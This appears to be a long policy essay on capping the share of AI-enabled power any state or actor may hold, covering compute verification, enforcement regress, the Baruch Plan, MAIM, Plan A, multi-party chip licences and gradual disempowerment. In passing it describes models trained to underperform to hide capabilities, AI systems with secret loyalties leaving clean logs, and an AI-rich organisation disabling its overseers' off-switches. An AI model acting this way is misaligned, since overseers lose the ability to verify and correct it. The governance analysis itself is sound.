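Inspectors can count ships, aircraft and missile launchers, but they would struggle to check the AI inside them. Counting drones, for example, would not show whether they need a human's permission to fire. Even if inspectors could read the software, an update might change it the next day. The owner would also have good reason to refuse access, since a rival could use the code to learn how to defeat the weapon. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) say in *Verification for International AI Governance* that detailed regulation of mobile AI-enabled devices such as weapons faces severe political challenges.

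Capability is even harder to verify, because a developer can hide its best model or train it to underperform. Barnett adds that standard tests often miss important capabilities, which makes it hard to judge risk from the scores.

A developer also cannot prove that it has deleted a dangerous model. Training leaves many copies on many chips, and the leading openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. An honest developer could delete every copy and still be unable to convince a rival, so stopping the training of a prohibited model would be easier than confirming its deletion.

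Inspectors checking decision authority could read the rules, logs and software permissions. A military system might require digital signatures from three officials before an attack, and a flexHEG might be able to prove that the requirement was in force. It could not prove that the three had decided independently, or that two of them were not taking orders from the third. An AI system with a secret loyalty could likewise leave records that showed nothing wrong. Inspectors could therefore verify much less about decision authority than about compute.

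### Does tracking chips require a surveillance state?

Several critics said Plan A would create an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten replies that the rules would apply to chip factories, their customers and data centres, while ordinary people could keep their devices without a licence. An H100 chip costs about $40,000 and is not found in cheap laptops. The essay compares the plan with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. The author roughly estimates that chip-making would go from about as heavily regulated as the average American industry to more heavily regulated than 95% of them.

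The essay concedes that the plan would substantially restrict freedom. Besides this heavier regulation, governments might temporarily tax consumer hardware, and from 2030 companies could no longer train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The plan's requirement to publish methods would only partly make up for the lack of new open-weight models, because training a comparable model from those methods takes a lot of compute.

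The reply is convincing for counting chips in today's large data centres. It is weaker for the MIRI draft, whose 16-chip limit would affect university laboratories and small companies. It also does not address concerns about monitoring people, such as intelligence agencies watching researchers. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for data traffic that might indicate a training run spread over many sites, which would mean monitoring networks that everyone uses.

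The objection becomes stronger the longer a cap lasts. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that completely stopping improvements in chips and algorithms might need "authoritarian-seeming interventions", and the plan aims to finish before they become necessary. Under a permanent cap, governments would have to inspect smaller and smaller machines as the technology improved, or let more of them go unwatched. Leaving small machines alone would be reasonable if the cap limited only shares of compute, since they would add little to anyone's total. If the cap also had to keep everyone below a fixed level of dangerous capability, inspectors might eventually have to monitor home computers.

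## Who could enforce a cap without becoming dominant?

Suppose a cap allows each actor 20% of the world's AI-enabled power, and an actor at the limit tries to overpower the others. Better algorithms and a single command make each unit of its power worth 1.5 units of anyone else's. A single enforcer would need more than 30% to defeat it, which is above the cap. At the same ratio, a second body able to restrain the enforcer would need more than 45%, and a third able to restrain the second would need more than 67.5%. The third could not exist, because the violator and the first two bodies would already hold more than 95%.

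The enforcement regress is the problem that an enforcer bound by the cap is too weak to enforce it, while exempting the enforcer creates the dominant actor that the cap was meant to prevent.

The regress assumes that one body does all the enforcing and that it needs the same kind of power it restrains. Both assumptions can fail. Many actors, all subject to the cap, might enforce it together. Or an enforcer might only be able to stop others, as someone who can cut a factory's electricity can halt the factory but not run it. But an enforcer that can stop others can easily command them by threatening to do so. A state that could switch off another country's hospitals could dictate that country's trade policy, and on the republican view it would dominate the country even if it never did so.

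### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed a central enforcer for nuclear technology on 14 June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, called for an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every activity that could dangerously advance weapons development, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said the Authority had to lead the world in atomic knowledge to be able to recognise misuse. The Spectator (1946) agreed that inspection was not enough, because inspectors would not always know what to look for, and concluded that every state would have to surrender sovereign rights to the Authority.

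Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a punishment, but Baruch insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", because there would be no time for debate. He estimated that another country would need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but perhaps 12 months or less if it seized a plant.

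Baruch proposed no army for the Authority in his speech, so someone else would have had to punish violators. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* summarises a later version of the plan, in which the Authority would report serious violations to the treaty's members and the United Nations, and a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence. In practice, that would probably have meant a war led by the United States.

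The plan also had a less centralised safeguard, which was to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles across the world. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, the State Department study that Baruch drew on, explained that if one country seized the plants on its territory, other countries would have similar plants on theirs.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal within days. The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), reported that it would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan. According to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), the Authority would have decided by majority vote, outside the Security Council's control, and the United States could count on the majority. The timing was also unequal, because the United States would give up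 its bombs only once the system of control and punishment was working.

Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many other delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". But better terms might not have been enough to secure an agreement. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

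Under the Baruch Plan, the Authority enforcing the limits would itself have needed a check. Without a veto, the Soviet Union would have depended on whoever controlled the Authority's majority. An equivalent authority for AI would be harder to trust, because it would need to be at the frontier itself to recognise dangerous AI research. Its own systems could then help it persuade, spy on or attack the states it supervised.

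### Can the other actors enforce the cap together?

If there is no central enforcer, the remaining actors have to combine against a violator. Let *c* be the violator's share of power, *q* the fraction of everyone else's power that joins in, and *k* the violator's advantage, meaning how many units of the others' strength each of its own units is worth. If strengths simply add up, the coalition wins when

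*q*(1 − *c*) > *kc*

With *k* at 1.5, a violator that holds 25% of the power loses only if actors holding more than half of the rest join against it. A violator that holds 40% ties even if all the others join.

| Violator's share | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 38% | 50% |
| 25% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 30% | 43% | 64% | 86% |
| 40% | 67% | 100% | Impossible |

*Fraction of the others' power that must join (the coalition needs slightly more than the figure shown)*

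How hard a cap is to enforce depends on the violator's share when the others act, which will be above the cap. If a state under a 25% cap reaches 30% before anyone responds, the fraction that must join rises from 50% to 64% at *k* = 1.5. The cap therefore has to be low enough that the others can still enforce it if inspectors find a breach late.

A lead in algorithms also raises *k*. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year, a six-month lead makes *k* about 2.4, and all the other actors together could not defeat a violator with a 30% share.

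Even if the other states are strong enough together to enforce the cap, each may leave the work to the rest. Suppose a violator holds 25%, *k* is 1.5, and five other states hold 15% each. The coalition needs more than *k* times the violator's share, or 37.5%, so at least three of the five must join. All five benefit if the violator backs down, but only those that join lose trade, money or soldiers. If each state independently has a 60% chance of joining, enough of them join 68% of the time. One state's decision changes the result only if exactly two of the other four join, which has a 35% chance. Its government would therefore weigh all its losses from joining against about a third of the benefit.

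Spreading power more widely makes free-riding worse, so a cap low enough to prevent domination could leave no one with much reason to enforce it. If 75 small states held 1% each, for example, the coalition would need 38 of them, and any one state's decision would matter only about 2% of the time.

A treaty could reduce free-riding by specifying what each member must do after a breach and penalising members that fail to do it. It could also start with easy measures, such as cutting off the violator's supply of new chips, which would require only a few countries to take part. But an embargo would not affect the chips the violator already had, and it would be useless against a state that made its own.

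Collective enforcement escapes the regress because no member has to exceed the cap. But a coalition that can punish a violator can also attack an innocent state, as Simpson's three masters can, so a body outside the coalition should decide whether a breach has occurred. It would need credibility and access to evidence, but no force of its own.

### Threats of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a less demanding kind of enforcement in 2025. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. If one state aggressively seeks to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly degrading its training runs and escalate to missile strikes on its data centres. Hendrycks,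 Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position.

In the formula, easy sabotage means a low *k*. If destroying a unit of AI capacity takes a tenth as much strength as building one, *k* is 0.1, and a violator with 40% has to fear an attacker with a little over 4%. Several states could then enforce the cap without any of them being dominant. But the same states could just as easily sabotage an actor that had obeyed the cap.

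*To MAIM or Not to MAIM* calls the scheme unrealistic and warns that the AI race gives states more reason to strike a competitor's infrastructure first. It recommends security measures that would make AI systems harder to destroy. These would make a surprise attack less tempting, but they would also raise *k* and weaken the threat MAIM depends on.

The trigger is another weakness. Radar can detect a missile launch within minutes, and everyone agrees on what it means, but experts might argue for weeks about whether a training run was a bid for dominance. A share cap has a clearer trigger, but a government is unlikely to risk war with a nuclear power for holding 31% of the world's compute instead of 30%. A violator could therefore grow in steps too small to justify an attack. MAIM might stop an open attempt at dominance, but enforcing a percentage cap would also require milder penalties for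 smaller breaches.

### Plan A's exposed data centres

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would deliberately make sabotage easier. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted "continue" messages. China would put its data centres in Canada, where its chips would need messages from the United States. If either country broke the deal, the other would stop the messages and destroy the data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox that this is meant to return the world to roughly where it was before the deal.

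The threat has to be severe because the plan restrains software but lets compute grow. Forethought calculates that compute would increase about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. A runaway that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

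Enforcement would have to be extremely fast. Forethought worries that a violator could otherwise copy its models and methods to a safe location, disable the shutdown mechanism and fly in troops to defend its data centres. One remedy would be to ban each country from having any military presence near its own data centres.

Forethought is most concerned that the victim of a breach might choose not to retaliate. Under Plan A, the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks could deter a state from punishing a breach. If China destroyed American data centres in response to one, the United States would destroy China's. The two countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots to prevent rapid rebuilding, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy. A government that was unsure whether the breach was dangerous might delay until it was too late.

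Forethought suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a breach. That might make the threat credible, but the problem of who controls the enforcer would remain, because anyone who could alter the systems, or trick them into detecting a false breach, could wreck the world economy.

The arrangement also becomes harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres might have to be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's compute by itself, and China and Europe might break the deal together.

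Carrying out the threat would increase the concentration that a share cap is meant to prevent. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the compute in use, China 20% and the rest of the world 45%. The parties also keep older chips in storage, which the threat doesn't cover, and about 80% of those are American and 8% Chinese. If China enforced the deal by destroying everything else, the United States would have about 80% of the remaining compute and China would be much further behind than before.

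Two evenly matched countries that could destroy each other's compute would not need a stronger body above them, so Plan A avoids the regress between the United States and China. It does less for other countries, which *Introducing Plan A* expects to join as observers with little voting power, in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth.

### Keys held by several parties

Aarne and Petrie describe mutual vetoes over chips as a less destructive version of MAIM. A bloc could withhold the operating licence, a signed digital message that the chips need to keep running, instead of bombing a data centre. The bloc could reverse this and could apply it to only some of a violator's chips, so it suits small breaches of a share cap.

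The number of signatures a licence needs determines who has power over whom. Suppose there are five blocs, and each always signs for its own chips.

| Signatures needed | What it takes to stop a bloc's chips | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Nothing the other blocs do can stop them | A violator licenses itself |
| 3 of 5 | Three of the other four refuse | Three blocs can shut down an innocent one |
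| 5 of 5 | One other bloc refuses | Any bloc can blackmail any other |

Aarne and Petrie suggest the first arrangement as a protection against abuse, because all the major states would have to agree to disable anyone's devices. It would work well against companies and small countries, but not against the states that issue the licences. For a cap on great powers, it would be better to require agreement from an intermediate number of states. This resembles collective enforcement, except that refusing to sign is far less of a burden than going to war, so states have less reason to free-ride.

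The chips could also enforce the rules automatically and accept rule changes only if all the major parties signed them. No party could then escape the cap by announcing its withdrawal. A state that made its own chips could start producing unrestricted ones, but the others would have time to respond while it built up a stock.

In the worst failure, one state would secretly find a way to free its chips from the rules, then refuse to sign the update that would repair the flaw. Everyone else would still be bound, and the requirement that every state sign, meant to prevent unilateral changes, would protect the violator. The violator could do even more damage under a design like Aarne and Petrie's, in which each set of rules expires after, say, three months so that owners have to install updates. It could refuse to sign any new rules and wait for its rivals' chips to lock. Letting a majority extend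 the old rules would keep those chips running, but it wouldn't repair the flaw. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a one-sided failure could make these agreements unacceptable to major states.

They therefore expect an agreement to be more stable if the chips only report violations and do not prevent them. Each side could then abandon its own restraint as soon as it caught the other cheating. They model this as a choice between two blocs. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning an AI race is worth *U*, a race has a probability *d* of ending in catastrophe for both, and the first to cheat wins a race that avoids catastrophe with probability *p*, then cheating does not pay as long as

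*U*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1

With *U* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, a bloc would cheat only if it thought *p* was above 74%. If winning were worth 2, the threshold would drop to 56%. The numbers are guesses, but in this model fast detection matters because it reduces the head start a cheating bloc can gain.

This model needs no enforcer, because violating the cap would restart a race that neither side wants. It works only for blocs that could compete in that race. A country with 2% of the world's compute cannot deter a superpower by threatening to stop complying, so it would need a share in the licensing keys or a place in a coalition.

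### Divided institutions

The political scientist Daniel Deudney gives a more general account of order without a ruler in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argues that people are insecure both under anarchy, where nobody restrains their neighbours, and under hierarchy, where nobody restrains the ruler. His alternative, which he calls "negarchy", is a system of mutual restraints that prevents both. His main example is the United States before the Civil War. The states had joined a union that kept them from fighting one another, but they had their own militias, and the federal army had only about 16,000 men in 1860.

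A cap could use a similar design. Suppose a central body has 5% of the world's power and five members have 19% each. If one member attacks the rest with a *k* of 1.5, defeating it takes more than 28.5%. The central body has only 24% with one other member, but 43% with two, so it can organise enforcement but cannot carry it out alone. If the attacker captured the central body, it would have 24%, and the other four members could still defeat it with about half of their combined 76%.

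This design avoids the regress in theory, but it still depends on members acting when called on. In the American example, the union could not settle its dispute over slavery peacefully, and the Civil War left the federal government much stronger. Deudney adds that nuclear weapons tend to undermine mutual restraint because someone may have to decide to use them within minutes, which leaves the decision to very few people. AI could shorten decision times further.

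The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal that extends MAIM, would give far more power to an international organisation, which would gather most frontier compute at a few remote sites and develop advanced AI there. The organisation could punish a member by restricting its access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to compute in general. Harsher penalties would need more votes.

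The members would have ways to stop the organisation. Perhaps 30% of them could together switch off its compute remotely. If that failed, any state with suitable missiles could destroy its sites, which would be far from cities to limit casualties. The organisation could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and developing defences.

By any measure used here, the organisation would exceed a 30% cap, so its members' safety would depend entirely on the off-switches. With 20 members, any six could stop a dangerous project, but they could also threaten to shut down the world's AI unless their demands were met. Raising the threshold would make such blackmail harder, but the organisation would then need to win over fewer members to protect itself. An organisation with the world's best AI might also find a way to disable the switches before its members realised they needed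 them. The strategy therefore only shifts the problem of who can check the enforcer, unless the switches and missiles work independently of everything the organisation controls.

### Enforcement inside a state

A government that caps the power of companies is usually much stronger than any of them. That strength ordinarily makes regulation work, but it becomes dangerous when the government itself might use AI to seize permanent power. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo points out that nuclear weapons are of little use in a domestic power struggle, whereas superintelligence would be extremely effective. Aarne and Petrie observe that if a country's armed forces consist largely of AI systems, whoever controls those systems controls the country.

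International enforcement of a cap may not stop a government from becoming dominant within its own country. Plan A, for instance, leaves each country to regulate its own companies. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan overlooks how AI could concentrate power further in China's Party-state. China could stay within its agreed share of the world's compute while the Party took control of that entire share. In the United States, he notes, companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts decide claims about property and the constitution. He treats these as obstacles to adopting the plan quickly, but they would also keep a president from using a cap on companies to take control of their compute.

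Chip licences could weaken those protections. If a government alone issued the licences for chips on its territory, it could switch off the chips used by a newspaper, an opposition party or a company that refused an order. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always permit some computation, such as small clusters or models already approved as safe, whatever the authorities decided. They also propose that states write protections into their laws or constitutions. These measures would help ordinary users but would not prevent a president from using the military's own AI.

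One answer is to divide control within the state by having large military AI systems require fresh signatures from two of three bodies, for example the executive, the legislature and the highest court. A court has no troops, and today it depends on officials to carry out its orders. If those officials were AI systems loyal to the president, the court could still refuse to sign, and the systems would stop if the legislature refused too. The president would need time to remove the locks or replace the chips, which would give the other branches and the public time to react.

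This would escape the regress only if the keyholders were independent. A president who appointed the judges and controlled the legislature's majority would in effect hold all three keys. A foreign keyholder would be harder to capture, but few governments would let another country decide whether their army works.

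## Would a world of capped powers be safer than one dominant power?

The most serious argument against caps is that some dangers may be impossible to control without a dominant power. Capped powers find it hard to enforce anything because, unlike a dominant power, none of them is strong enough to do it alone.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as having a single agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation. It could be a world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Any of these could solve problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve together, such as arms races. A singleton created before a breakthrough might also share the gains more fairly than a state that made the breakthrough first and kept them. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a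 singleton would eventually form.

### Dangers that independent states may not contain

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world greatly strengthens its policing or its global governance. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts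 that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

One kind of black ball is a technology that makes mass destruction easy, such as a way for anyone to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty, which in a world of 8 billion means more than 8,000 people. Governments could not remove the materials quickly, so they would have to watch everyone closely enough to stop attacks in preparation. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a camera and microphone around their neck, with AI analysing the recordings. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output.

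If one release of an engineered virus could kill billions, every state would need such controls. A state that refused them, perhaps to protect its citizens' privacy, would endanger all the others, and someone would have to be able to compel it. Bostrom says that, for this argument, a superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency would in theory be enough.

A share cap does nothing directly about this danger, because a terrorist with a home laboratory holds a negligible share of the world's power. It might make the danger worse by ruling out any superpower that could compel a reluctant state to act.

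### A race that nobody can leave

Bostrom also worries about technologies that give powerful states a reason to take terrible risks. In a race to build superintelligence, the leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to a more reckless rival.

A simple game shows how this can happen. Suppose states A and B are each building such a system. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth 10, and a catastrophe that destroys both is worth 0. A state that rushes beats a careful one, but each state that rushes has an independent 30% chance of causing the catastrophe. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives the average payoffs, with A's first.

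| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 55, 55 | 7, 70 |
| **A rushes** | 70, 7 | 27, 27 |

A does better by rushing whatever B does: it gets 70 instead of 55 if B is careful, and 27 instead of 7 if B rushes. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 27, though each would have got 55 if both had been careful. A single power that ran both projects would have no reason to rush one to beat the other.

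A cap could make the race more dangerous by adding competitors. A 30% cap requires at least four holders. If all four rush, the chance of catastrophe is 76%, compared with 51% for two. Each of the four would still do better by rushing.

If a state that rushed alone had more than a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe, its average payoff would be below 55, and it would prefer to stay careful as long as its rival did. It might still rush if it expected its rival to. The two states would then need good evidence about the risk and each other's intentions more than they needed a ruler.

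### Does one dominant power keep the peace?

Political scientists disagree about whether war is more likely when power is concentrated or when it is balanced. In *The War Ledger* (1980), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler argued that the danger is greatest when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the leading state. Among the strongest powers from 1860 to 1975, they found major wars only when one power was overtaking another, and only about half of those cases led to war.

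*The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 1999) argued that American dominance after the Cold War was durable and peaceful, provided the United States stayed involved abroad. It held that no other state could hope to win a contest for leadership, and that the United States could settle disputes among other states because everyone knew the side it backed would win.

Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist of the balance of power, expected other great powers to emerge soon and restore the balance. But he did not hold that a balance guarantees peace. *Unrest Assured* (Monteiro, 2011) points out that Waltz at first counted peace as part of a system's stability but later used the word only for how long the system lasts. Waltz also preferred two great powers to several, partly because having several makes it easier for allies to drag them into war. A 30% cap would rule out a two-power world.

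Monteiro argues that a world with one great power has its own kinds of war. A small state that quarrels with the dominant power has no other great power to protect it. The small state may build up its weapons because it is unsure what the dominant power intends, and the dominant power may attack to stop it. If the dominant power withdraws from world affairs instead, other states may fight one another.

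| | 1816–1945: several great powers | 1946–1989: two | 1990–2011: one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving great powers | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |

Monteiro's 59% figure comes from 13 years of war out of 22, and the war in Afghanistan alone covers 11 of them. Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, calls the measure a "very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". By most other measures, including the number of wars and a person's chance of dying in one, he considers the period after 1990 the most peaceful since the modern state system began. Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, also finds the period more peaceful than theorists predict. But battle deaths have risen since Wohlforth wrote, with the wars in Syria, Ethiopia and Ukraine.

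Even if the period was peaceful, American dominance may not be the reason. Mueller (2020) attributes the peace to a growing aversion to war. Nuclear weapons and trade may also have contributed. Monteiro himself says that the period is too short to test such theories, and a single case is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence is even less informative about a singleton. Monteiro's theory covers a world in which other states can defy the dominant power and nuclear-armed states can still deter an attack. He says the theory would no longer apply if one state could control how all the others behaved abroad, which is what people fear from a decisive lead in AI.

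Organski and Kugler's finding suggests that the transition to a cap could be dangerous. If compute is a fair guide to power, a 30% cap would bring the United States down from about three-quarters of the world total while China rose towards the same limit, which is the kind of catching up they found dangerous. The danger might ease once both had reached the cap, because neither could then pull far ahead.

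### Mistakes that nobody outside can correct

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom raises a practical objection to dominance, separate from the moral one. If one state adopts a ruinous economic system, others overtake it, some of its people leave, and better-run neighbours give reformers a model. Nothing outside a singleton could correct it in these ways. Surveillance and other security technology might also let a bad singleton last forever. A good one might preserve a variety of societies to reduce the danger, but it could also choose not to.

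Outside pressure corrects bad government slowly, though. The Soviet economy took decades to fall far enough behind for its leaders to attempt serious reform. If AI speeds up research and weapons production, a badly governed state could do permanent damage long before competition weakened it. Better-governed neighbours also couldn't undo the release of a virus. Having several independent powers therefore protects people much better against bad laws and economic stagnation than against sudden catastrophes.

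### Could capped powers share one institution?

Capped powers could create joint institutions for particular dangers and stay independent in everything else. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox during the Cold War, and the disease was gone by 1980. Bostrom's argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* requires an authority that can reliably settle disputes, but only those where failure would be devastating.

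Time is the main difficulty. Bostrom points out that one reluctant country can delay an agreement for decades, and that by the time it joins, another may have changed its mind. But if a published biology paper turned out to contain a recipe for a cheap weapon, governments might have only days or hours to respond, so they would have to set up the institution and agree on its powers beforehand.

Joint institutions would have to deal with a member that refused to cooperate. Four large powers could probably force a small country to let inspectors into its laboratories, but forcing one of the four would be much harder. If a weapon were easy to copy, one country without safeguards could be enough to cause a disaster. Joint institutions are therefore more promising for dangers that build up slowly or need rare equipment.

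### Can defence keep up?

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software, better air filtering, faster vaccines and tools for checking claims online. Where defence is easy, small communities can stay free without a powerful protector, as Switzerland long did behind its mountains. If he is right, better defences would remove part of the case for one dominant power and make a cap less risky.

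Some defences work against weapons nobody has seen yet. If each person with a new virus would infect three others, filters and ultraviolet lamps that prevented 70% of infections would reduce this to 0.9, and the outbreak would die out. But if a virus were engineered to infect ten, each person would still infect three, and cases would triple with each round of infection. An AI system might design such a virus in days, but fitting filters in the world's buildings would take years.

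Bostrom supports developing protective technology before the weapons it protects against. He doubts that this would be enough if protection is far harder to develop than the weapon, or if attack keeps the advantage even when technology is fully mature. Nobody knows how common such cases will be. Even Buterin, a leading advocate of dispersed power, does not rely on defence alone. In a 2025 essay he suggested that the world should be able to cut its available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Under his proposal, large AI chips would need a weekly operating licence from several international bodies.

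### Ending a race by agreement

States could also escape a race through an agreement if each can check that the others are complying. In the game above, suppose that A secretly rushes and B has a chance *q* of finding out early enough to rush as well. A then gets 27 if B finds out in time and 70 if not, for an average of 70 − 43*q*. Keeping the agreement gives A 55, so A does better by keeping it if *q* is above about 35%. Inspectors could therefore miss most violations and still deter cheating, though they would have to catch a larger share if winning were worth more.

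Detecting violations quickly matters more than inspecting thoroughly. If inspectors came once a month and A needed three weeks to win with a secret project, A could start just after one visit and finish before the next. Continuous monitoring of large data centres would remove the gap between visits, but only while dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware.

Agreements between states would do little about cheap weapons, because a terrorist group is not a party to them and does not fear an arms race. This case gives the strongest reason of any of Bostrom's cases for some kind of global authority, but it does not show that the authority must have most of the world's power.

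### Which singletons would a cap forbid?

A share cap would clearly forbid a world dictatorship, since one person would hold everything. Whether it would forbid a democratic world government depends on the aggregation rule. If the rule counted that government as one actor, its share would be far more than 30%, even if every adult had an equal vote. If the rule counted the member states separately, the arrangement might formally comply, but the central government could still overpower any of them.

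A narrow global authority could comply with the caps more easily. It might need only 1% of the world's compute and no army to inspect laboratories and block particular experiments. It would not be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because its members could overthrow it. It might still breach a cap on decision authority, since it alone would make one kind of decision for the whole world. The drafters would have to exempt it and define its powers tightly enough that it could not use the exemption to expand.

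Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include an order with no central government. A moral code would qualify if everyone followed it and favoured others who did, and if it coordinated world society towards common goals. A cap that all powers enforced on one another would have some of the same features. It would probably be too limited to qualify, because it would restrict how much power each could hold without coordinating their response to other problems, such as a pandemic.

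A world government might also arise without anyone planning it. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar argue that if AI progress were fast and concentrated enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. It might automate most of the economy, disarm its rivals without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The project's board would then effectively decide what happened to the world.

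MacAskill and Hadshar tentatively suggest preparing for this by having a coalition of democracies run the project. Each country would have a fixed, weighted share of the votes, so none could gain control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps by adding digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after a set number of years, when AI might be able to help people design something better. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project would respect their sovereignty.

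If this plan succeeded, the coalition would violate a 30% cap that treated it as one actor. A cap on each member's votes would suit the plan well and would prevent the United States from running the project alone. But it would protect only the members. Outsiders would depend on the coalition's goodwill, however evenly the members divided power among themselves.

MacAskill and Hadshar illustrate the value of having several governments in charge by supposing that any one leader has a 20% chance of trying to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders would all have to take part, the chance drops to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, assuming they fail independently. One reader of their note objects that politics in democratic countries could merge into a single global contest, so that all the governments fail together. Even a 5% chance of that would raise the total risk to over 5%, about 30 times the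 original estimate. A cap would have the same problem, since five capped powers offer little protection if one movement, or one maker of AI advisers, captures them all.

### Competition that pushes people out

A world of capped powers might avoid both a dictator and a catastrophe and still leave people with little control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can fill all these roles better, these institutions may keep growing while serving people less and less, even if no AI system plans to take over.

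Competition pushes companies and states to rely on AI instead of people. A company that insists on human review of every major decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide at once. A state that relies on people for defence or economic planning may fall behind one that relies on AI. A government that lives on oil revenue instead of taxes has less need to listen to its citizens, and income from AI could have the same effect almost everywhere. Voters might still choose their leaders, but those leaders would depend on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means.

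A cap limits what the winner of this competition can gain, but it does not end the competition and might intensify it in one respect. An actor that has reached its compute limit cannot add chips, so it has to get more out of those it has, and one way to do that is to remove slow human approvals.

A cap on each AI system's share would not detect the problem either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk that arises from many agents together, with no single decisive event. If ten thousand separate AI systems made 95% of a country's important decisions, each would make less than 0.01% on average. To catch this, a rule would have to count the combined share of all AI systems or reserve a minimum share of decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking related quantities, such as AI's share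 of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

Nobody knows whether the process would go that far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. Workers losing their jobs would have a reason to vote for limits while their votes still counted. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that a country that gives up AI's economic benefits to protect its people's influence could fall behind countries that do not. The limits they consider, such as compulsory human oversight and higher taxes on AI revenue, would therefore depend on international coordination. They add that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

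A single dominant power would have no rival to fall behind, so a democratic one could keep people in charge of important decisions even if that made it less efficient. But it wouldn't need its citizens' work any more than a capped state would. If it stopped listening to them, they would have no other country to move to.

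## Why would a leader accept a limit on itself?

The leader would lose the most under a share cap, and once its lead is decisive, nobody else can impose a cap on it. It would therefore have to agree while it still has something to fear from others. Political scientists who study war have analysed a similar bargain, in which a rising state tries to reassure a rival that could still attack it.

### Promises that a stronger state could break

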